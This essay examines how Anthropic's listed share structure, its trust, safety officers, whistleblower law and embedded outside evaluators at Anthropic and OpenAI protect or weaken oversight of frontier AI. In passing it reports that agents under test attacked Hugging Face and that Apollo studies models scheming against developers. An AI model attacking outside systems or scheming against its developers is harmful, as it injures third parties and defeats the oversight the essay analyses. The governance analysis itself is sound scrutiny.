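| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% | Elect the other three directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Vote on a few matters, including certain protections |
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | 49.9% between them | Very little while the founders agree with one another |
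| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None | Nothing by voting, except where the law requires a vote |

Class T has no expiry date and no economic value. Anthropic describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized" members, a count that includes empty seats.

Zinner adds that the trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four seats. If the trustees and whoever gives that approval could not agree on a candidate, the trust would have only three of the six directors and would lose its working majority without anyone removing a director.

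Investors no longer have a board seat reserved for them. According to loops, the last private-company charter let holders of voting preferred stock elect one director and common stockholders elect two. All three seats now go to a general vote, in which the founders have the majority. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they will generally not affect the outcome of any vote or director election, "regardless of how they vote".

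Public investors paid about $81 billion for shares in the offering. By a rough calculation from the published share numbers, those shares carry about 4% of the general vote.

Amazon holds 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, before a slight dilution from the underwriters' extra shares, but all of it is nonvoting Class N stock. If either company sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and gain a vote, though only within the 49.9% of voting power that all Class A holders share. Rijo, citing the October exhibits, reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Since the final prospectus gives a higher figure, either the cap applies to a narrower measure of the stake or the parties changed it.

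### Seven founders and one share

The founders' company has seven members: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. They decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so four of them can control 50.1% of the general vote. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A vote, so the other shareholders in effect decide (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

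That should be rare while all seven take part, because seven yes-or-no votes always produce a majority. It could happen if one person abstained or left and the other six split evenly.

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a majority of the founders still at the company controls the share. As founders leave, fewer people are needed for that majority, from three when five remain to two when three remain. Class F ends only after the number of founders at the company has stayed below three for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave.

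Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If they all do so and the number of shares stays about the same, they will together own less than 2% of Anthropic and still cast 50.1% of its general votes. This could make them better guardians of the mission, since they would gain less from a profitable but dangerous release. They would also lose less from a bad decision, which is Fried and Reiter's complaint about overseers who answer to nobody.

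The founders can also remove the three directors they elect. Anthropic's board is not yet classified, so under Delaware's default rule a majority of the general vote can remove those directors without cause. On Fried and Reiter's reading of the earlier charter, the trust can remove the other four at will. Anthropic's directors therefore have hardly any protection from removal by the group that chose them.

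### The trustees after the listing

The prospectus makes the trustees' position clearer but not much more secure. They still serve one-year terms, which their colleagues can renew any number of times, and the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. One of the five places was empty when Anthropic filed the prospectus, so an appointment needed votes from three of the four trustees in office, and any two could block it.

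Anthropic's trustees have no term limit, which helps a trustee whose colleagues want to keep them. At Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, Magnum used a nine-year limit to remove the longest-serving directors. But an Anthropic trustee who loses the others' support can still expect to leave within a year.

The trustees must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before making an appointment. The committee has no vote on their choice, but its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. She can serve because Nasdaq does not require an independent nominating committee at a "controlled company", where one holder or group has more than half of the voting power for electing directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* traces Anthropic's exemption to the trust's power over the board. The trust was supposed to make the board more independent of management, but its power also allows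 an executive to sit on the nominating committee.

An executive who hears of a candidate early can raise objections, and the trustees may listen. This gives management a regular part in choosing the people who oversee it, and no one outside the company has a matching right. The practice is not sinister in itself, since the 2023 design already required the trustees to consult the chief executive.

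Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The trust elected both, so the founders cannot remove them from the board through the general vote. But they are part-time directors with careers in medicine and corporate finance, and the trust can replace them at any time. OpenAI promised two states that its safety committee would have the power to halt releases, while Anthropic has made no comparable promise to an outside authority about its committee.

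Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. According to Popular AI, Anthropic denies that the trust has authority over strategy or day-to-day management. Directors who wanted to stop a release would have to rely on the board's general power over the company.

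### Who can now overrule the trust

Before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The old charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, allowed this through either a general vote of 85% or separate votes by three groups, two of which held preferred stock. The listed company has only five classes of common stock, so the separate votes cannot have survived in their old form.

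Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but he says so in a list of takeaways and gives no percentage. His conclusion fits what else is known about Class E stock, which Anthropic issues to employees other than the founders and which can vote only on "certain limited matters". Popular AI describes those matters as specified protections. Anthropic would have little reason to create stock with no economic rights and almost no votes unless it wanted employees to have a say on something important.

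The same facts would fit a stricter rule, under which weakening the trust needs consent from the employees and from someone else. Stokel-Walker's description suggests such a rule, since he writes that changes need substantial agreement from a variety of parties. Under Mowshowitz's reading, employees can help the founders defeat the trustees, while under the stricter rule they mainly make that harder. Mowshowitz's claim is more specific, and two groups that must each agree by a large majority would also count as "a variety of parties". But Mowshowitz's one-line summary is too brief to establish exactly whose consent is enough.

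Trustees have more protection against a change to the charter than against a change to the trust itself. Delaware law normally gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that would adversely alter its rights, and the trust is the only holder of Class T. Loops also found that the last private-company charter required the trust's consent, as well as supermajorities of several other classes, before Class T could become ordinary stock. Neither rule would stop an opponent who could replace the trustees, because the new trustees could consent.

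If the old 85% threshold still applied and covered all general votes, the founders' Class F shares would supply 50.1 percentage points. The remaining 34.9 would have to come from Class A's 49.9, which is about 70% of the Class A votes.

The founders also own Class A stock. They have about 1.7 billion shares between them, and Class A is about two-thirds of Anthropic's stock, which gives them roughly 14% of the Class A votes. The table applies that estimate to three hypothetical thresholds, which illustrate the effect of Class F and are not Anthropic's actual override rule.

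| Threshold, counting all general votes | Class A support needed in addition to Class F | Support needed from Class A holders other than the founders |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% | 22% |
| 75% | 50% | 42% |
| 85% | 70% | 65% |

Neither the founders, with about 57% of the general vote, nor the other shareholders, with about 43%, could reach any of these thresholds alone. To reach 85%, the founders would need wide support from the others. If the rule counted unvoted shares in the total, as the old one did, and a quarter of the other shareholders' Class A votes went unused, the founders would need 87% of those that were cast.

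The exception is a deadlock among the founders, which would give outside investors their best chance of defeating the trust. If the rule for splitting the founders' share applied to a vote on the trust, Class F votes would be divided in the same proportions as Class A votes, so an 85% vote among Class A holders would become an 85% vote overall. Founders who opposed the change could almost block it with their own 14%, but they would need a few more votes from other holders.

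If the rule depended on Class F and Class E alone, Class A holders would have no part in the decision, however many shares they bought. Before the listing, the founders needed some investors' support to change the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading, they now need employees' support instead.

### The coalition that won at OpenAI

The change protects trustees from a hostile fund or a takeover bidder, but much less in a dispute with Anthropic's own leaders. Altman and most of OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, a similar alliance at Anthropic could defeat the trustees by voting.

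If the trustees wanted to delay a model and their four directors outvoted the other three, investors who disliked the delay could sell their shares or complain. The founders could not remove the four directors through the general vote. They would have to persuade employees to help them overrule the trust. Those employees work for the founders, know them personally and may own a good deal of Anthropic stock. With the company listed, they could also see every day how the delay was affecting the stock's value.

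Managers hire and dismiss staff, so over several years they also influence who is in this electorate. The trustees have no such contact with staff.

There is still a reasonable case for giving employees the vote. They could wreck the company by leaving even without a vote, and a formal vote is slower and less destructive than a mass resignation. They also know more about the models than investors do. Many might side with the trustees, and the founders would then fail. A trust that had lost both the founders and a large majority of the staff would struggle to carry out its decisions under any legal rule.

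That argument is strongest when the trustees are clearly wrong. It is weaker when staff are excited about a new model and the evidence of danger is uncertain, because an overseer is most useful when nearly everyone in the company wants to go ahead. In that case, a worried minority of staff could protect the trustees if the threshold for the employees' vote were 85%, but not if it were a bare majority.

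The founders may also be able to remove the trust's directors less openly, by changing who qualifies to be a director. Delaware lets stockholders amend a company's bylaws, which can set qualifications for directors. Class F alone could pass such an amendment unless Anthropic's charter requires more than a majority. Magnum removed directors at Ben & Jerry's in a similar way. A Delaware court would probably strike down a bylaw that contradicted the trust's rights in the charter, and the trust's majority on the board might be able to repeal it. But a condition that sounded sensible, such as a limit on outside jobs, would be harder to challenge than an open attempt to dismiss the trust's directors.

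### When the founders have gone

Once Class F ends, Class A holders will have the whole general vote and will elect three of the seven directors. The board will then split into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove the directors of such a board only for cause.

The staggered terms add little to the trust's security as long as Class T exists, because Class A holders could win every seat open to them and still have only three of the seven directors. The terms would mainly slow down a change among those three, who might otherwise all lose their seats at one annual meeting.

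They would matter much more if Class T had also been eliminated and public shareholders elected the entire board. A hostile majority would then need two annual elections to control the board, which would delay a takeover by about a year but not stop a patient buyer.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave. It would then be the most powerful shareholder, with a majority of the board and no other shareholder holding 50.1%, but "run" slightly overstates its role because the trustees would still not manage the company. Their security would also depend on what happened to the founders' role in overruling them. The trustees would be almost impossible to overrule if the rule required the founders' consent and nobody inherited that role, but they would answer to the staff if the employees alone kept the power.

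Anthropic has also provided for the end of Class T to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to the filing. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, even if someone not committed to the mission obtained the Class T stock.

A public benefit purpose is a weak substitute for a trust, because courts give directors wide freedom in balancing it against profit. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) also finds "wiggle room" in Anthropic's promise.

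The listing has at least made that promise easier to enforce. The stake a shareholder needs to sue over the balance has fallen from roughly $30 billion, at the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic expected, to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. A wealthy safety campaigner could now sue, and so could an investor who thinks the company is too cautious.

### Objections from both sides

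Frazier calls the arrangement one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he has seen, and also "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people. He notes that the founders helped choose the first trustees, which might preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. Only Neil Buddy Shah remains from that first group. The concern about independence still applies indirectly to the other trustees, because the founding trustees and their successors chose them.

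Roberto Tallarita discussed the filing with Frazier on a Lawfare podcast. *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) lists among their topics what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita had earlier pointed out that OpenAI's staff can leave for a less restricted company, and the same is true of Anthropic's. Class F stops an outsider from buying control of Anthropic, but a competitor could still hire its researchers after an unpopular decision by the trust.

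Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The four directors the trust elects are part of that machinery, but good election rules cannot make up for the lack of a clear procedure for stopping a release.

Investors complain instead that they supply the money but cannot replace anyone. Large funds have opposed unequal voting rights for years. KSL notes that big American companies have also largely moved away from staggered boards this century, because annual elections make directors more responsive to shareholders on issues such as pay and strategy.

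Unequal voting rights have spread despite these objections. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with unequal voting rights also beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. But investors are more willing to accept unequal votes from founders whose companies already look exceptional, so this is not good evidence that unequal votes improve a company. Most of those founders also did not share control with a trust that might deliberately give up profit.

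The listing also weakens one of Fried and Reiter's reasons for preferring Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the reason was that a supermajority of investors could end the trust's control. If the founders and employees now hold that power, outside investors must rely on them to use it. The founders may well do so if the trustees become unreasonable, since their company would suffer. They are less likely to act if they agree with a decision that costs investors money.

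### Suppliers and the first days of trading

Anthropic's suppliers have no votes, but Microsoft had none at OpenAI in 2023 and still influenced what happened there. Seven companies bought $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the public offering: Google, Microsoft, TSMC Partners and the chipmakers AMD, Broadcom, Micron and NVIDIA. All but Micron and TSMC already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, in some cases through partners. Their contracts include terms on when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses rent payments. Zinner notes that these contractual rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

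Such pressure could affect the trust even if no one mentioned it. Google's share purchase left another $10 billion available on certain conditions, and Rijo reports that Google could tie its funding to revenue targets. A long safety delay might reduce revenue and so cost Anthropic some of that money. Directors would then be weighing the model's risks against lost funding as well as lost sales.

For now, Anthropic has enough cash to withstand a costly disagreement. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales, and Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion. The total, about $248 billion, is three and a half times the $70.7 billion in contractual commitments that fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, but only a little over a quarter of its total commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. The trustees can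 probably risk such a disagreement more easily in the next year or two than later, when Anthropic may have to raise money again.

On Friday 20 November, the second day of trading, the shares fell back close to the $83 offer price before closing at $88.91. Buyers at the close paid about 7% more than the offer price for stock with almost no say over the company. The price reflects Anthropic's growth as well as its governance, so it is weak evidence of how investors would react if the trust blocked a profitable model. No such dispute between the trustees and shareholders is publicly known.

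## Safety staff and outside evaluators: protection below the board

Directors and trustees learn about dangerous models mainly from the people who test the models. In June 2026, for instance, OpenAI staff first linked suspicious activity to the tests that later led to the attack on Hugging Face. These testers are employees or, since late 2026, visitors from outside research groups. They have much less protection than the overseers who rely on them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, lets employers dismiss most employees at any time without giving a reason.

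### The teams OpenAI disbanded

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days, saying it would integrate the work more deeply into its other research. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic the same month.

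OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, lasted until October 2024. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that his colleagues would move to other teams. He wrote that no leading developer was ready, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He left partly because OpenAI restricted what he could publish.

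Altman announced a third group, the mission alignment team, on 25 September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had broken up the team and transferred its seven employees. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. Achiam became "chief futurist", a role he said would help ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*). Platformer describes the old team's purpose in nearly the same words, but other accounts say it worked on whether models reliably follow human intentions, so it is unclear how much safety research ended with it.

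None of this shows that OpenAI broke up a team for raising objections. Two of the three teams lost their leaders first, and many of the researchers continued their work elsewhere in the company. But a separate team can choose its own questions, and its leader can take concerns to the top of the company, while researchers spread across other groups usually answer to managers with products to launch. Whatever the motive, breaking up a team has nearly the same effect as bypassing it. A rule against dismissal would not have prevented this, because all seven members of the mission alignment team kept their jobs.

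Employees who left in order to speak out also used to risk losing money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and threatened in the paperwork to take back equity they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity back, and the company dropped the terms after they became public. The threat alone was probably enough to keep an employee quiet if most of their savings were in OpenAI stock.

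### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic makes one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, formally responsible for ensuring that the company properly designs and carries out its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. The officer also received anonymous reports from staff about breaches of the policy, and had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophe. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to directors instead.

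Anthropic has not published who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them, nor has it published any fixed term or removal protection. Unless a private contract provides otherwise, whoever assigned the job can presumably reassign it at any time, including to someone more willing to approve a release. The duty to notify the board lets the officer bypass the chief executive, but it does not protect an officer who does so.

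In practice the post has been more secure than that, because founders have held it. Sam McCandlish was the officer until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over. Both are among the seven people who now control the Class F stock, so it would be awkward for Dario Amodei to remove either of them. An ordinary employee who took the job later would not have this protection.

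Kaplan also has a conflict of interest. He helps lead the research that produces the models, and a founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Even if he gives away 80% of them, as the founders have pledged, he has been judging products that he helped build and partly owns.

### What a whistleblower can claim

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects whistleblowers among the safety staff of the largest AI developers. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. The protection applies to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. A catastrophic risk means a risk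 of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Few worries inside a company will be so clear-cut, but the statute also protects an employee who reasonably believes that the developer has broken SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An engineer who sees the company skip a test it promised in that framework is therefore protected when reporting it, without having to predict a disaster. This protection does not cover telling a journalist.

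If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Courts can award legal fees and issue temporary orders, which could in principle keep the employee in their job during the case. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Receiving these reports may help a part-time board more than the employee's right to sue does.

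New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027 and has no whistleblower provisions. Staff there rely on the state's general labour law, which protects people in any industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but no such federal law is known to be in force.

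The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has covered Anthropic since November. It forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud on shareholders, and it allows reinstatement. An Anthropic employee who thinks the company has misled investors about a model's safety can use it. The law does little for an employee who thinks the company has described a model accurately but should not release it.

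OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples include telling workers each year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. The code is voluntary, but the EU's whistleblower directive is law, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. An employer that dismisses someone after such a report must justify the dismissal. The directive's practical reach is limited because the developers do so much of their work in California.

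All these rules forbid retaliation, which is different from granting tenure. Suppose a tester reports a missing safeguard in March, the company dismisses the tester in April, and the model goes on sale in May. The tester may win substantial compensation in court two years later, but tenure would have kept the tester in the April meetings, before the model was released. Tenure also protects people who have made no formal report but have been difficult, as good testers often are.

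### The data protection officer

The closest existing model for a protected safety officer is the data protection officer in EU privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint one to check whether they handle personal data lawfully. Under Article 38(3), the officer takes no instructions on how to do this work, reports directly to the highest level of management, and "shall not be dismissed or penalised" by the organisation for performing their tasks.

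The EU's Court of Justice considered how far this protection goes in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). Leistritz, a German company, hired LH as its head of legal affairs in January 2018 and made her its data protection officer two weeks later. In July it gave her notice because it was reorganising and wanted to outsource its legal work and data protection.

German law goes further than the GDPR, so she did not have to show that Leistritz was punishing her. A company that is legally obliged to have a data protection officer can end that person's employment only for just cause, meaning facts so serious that the company cannot reasonably be expected to wait out the notice period. The protection continues for a year after the officer gives up the role. The lower German courts held that a reorganisation was not just cause and that the dismissal was invalid. Leistritz appealed, and Germany's Federal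 Labour Court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed a country to be this strict.

The Court held that it did. Article 38(3) forbids dismissing the officer for reasons related to their tasks, to keep them independent in that work. It does not regulate the rest of the employment relationship, so each country may add protection. But the Court also held that a national rule would undermine the GDPR if it prevented a company from ever dismissing an officer who no longer had the necessary professional qualities or was not doing the job properly.

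In X-FAB, a later German case, the Court took the same view of rules on removing an officer from the role itself, according to SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR*. It also held that an officer has a conflict of interest if another part of their job involves deciding why and how the company processes personal data. By that standard, Kaplan could hardly be both chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer.

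EU institutions must give their own data protection officers even stronger protection. They appoint each officer for a renewable term of three to five years, and can dismiss one only if the officer no longer meets the conditions for the job and the European Data Protection Supervisor, an outside authority, consents. The table compares these rules with SB 53.

| Rule | Dismissal because of the officer's work | Dismissal in a genuine reorganisation |
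|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Forbidden if the reason is a protected report | Allowed |
| GDPR, Article 38(3) | Forbidden | Allowed |
| German law, where the officer is mandatory | Forbidden | Forbidden without just cause |
| Rule for EU institutions | Forbidden | Forbidden while the officer still meets the conditions for the job |

A safety officer with Article 38(3) protection could refuse an instruction to soften a risk assessment, report directly to the board and keep the job after concluding that a model was unsafe. The officer could not stop the release, because the role, like a data protection officer's, would be only to advise and monitor. The officer also could not go to the press, because Article 38(5) imposes a duty of confidentiality. The company could still abolish the post in a reorganisation, if that was the real reason for removing the officer. OpenAI gave similar reasons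 for breaking up its teams, and outsiders could not check them.

The German rule would close that gap for the officer, but not for a team of seven working under them. Some German lawyers objected that such strict protection puts economic pressure on companies to keep a designated officer for a long time. The objection has some force in AI, because a safety officer's technical knowledge can go out of date within a couple of years. The Court's exception for officers who have lost their professional qualities would cover the clearest cases, but a company eager to remove an officer could also try to invoke it.

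Remedies for unlawful dismissal vary. Leistritz's dismissal of LH was void under German law, so she had a claim to her job. Chambers reports that the Brussels Labour Court awarded a data protection officer three months' salary after finding that the employer had not proved the dismissal was unconnected with the role. An award of that size would hardly deter a developer with billions of dollars at stake in a launch. Regulators can fine a company that breaches Article 38 far more, up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

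No American law gives an AI safety officer this kind of protection. A developer could promise it in an employment contract, but American courts seldom order a company to rehire someone it dismissed in breach of contract. The officer would probably receive damages instead, so this remedy too would come only after dismissal.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators are not employed by the developer, but they cannot work without access to its models and records, so withdrawing that access amounts to dismissing them. Control over publication matters almost as much, because unpublished findings put little pressure on the company.

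Until recently the developers kept both powers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with evaluators, who needed written approval before publishing anything. The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential.

The nonprofit METR obtained better terms in early 2026 for a joint study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could remove their own confidential information but had no right to approve the final report. They could also leave silently at any point before approving the release of that information, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR openly acknowledges that, because it needs good relations with companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither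 solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions. But even without a threat, METR behaved as Hamilton expected people to behave when someone else controls their livelihood.

The attack on Hugging Face led the companies to promise more. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman soon made a similar pledge. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

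Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report states its main conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable, safety-minded reason, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusions. METR was still able to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

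OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes Goodfire's arrangement but thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

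Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the evaluators can publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo's further terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

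Transluce controls the text of its report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This is a serious gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not yet been released. OpenAI also approves which staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant extra access. In return, Transluce may publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It can bring a dispute to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Those findings could be valuable to the committee, which is part-time and has no known staff of its own.

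Critics think the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee is unlikely to use this channel. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

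Neither company is known to have promised any of these evaluators notice before ending their access. Transluce describes its terms in some detail and mentions no notice period. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before METR's team moved in, concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. It adds that METR is too small and too close socially to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

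Anthropic has compared its visitors to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison fails on authority, because a bank cannot expel a government examiner. But METR can still put some pressure on Anthropic. It has already told the public that Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence, which outsiders could not otherwise have known. If Anthropic expelled METR after a critical report, the news would probably do more damage than the report. This protection depends on the evaluator being free to explain why it left, and the companies in METR's earlier study had kept the option of an exit without public explanation.

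Dropping an evaluator at the end of a pilot would attract less attention. Transluce's six weeks end in January 2027, and it and OpenAI intend to agree on a larger assessment early that year. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while negotiating the access it needs for the second. OpenAI could decline the larger assessment without expelling anyone, then choose another evaluator. Both companies have signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but replacing a tough evaluator with a gentler one would apparently still keep that promise.
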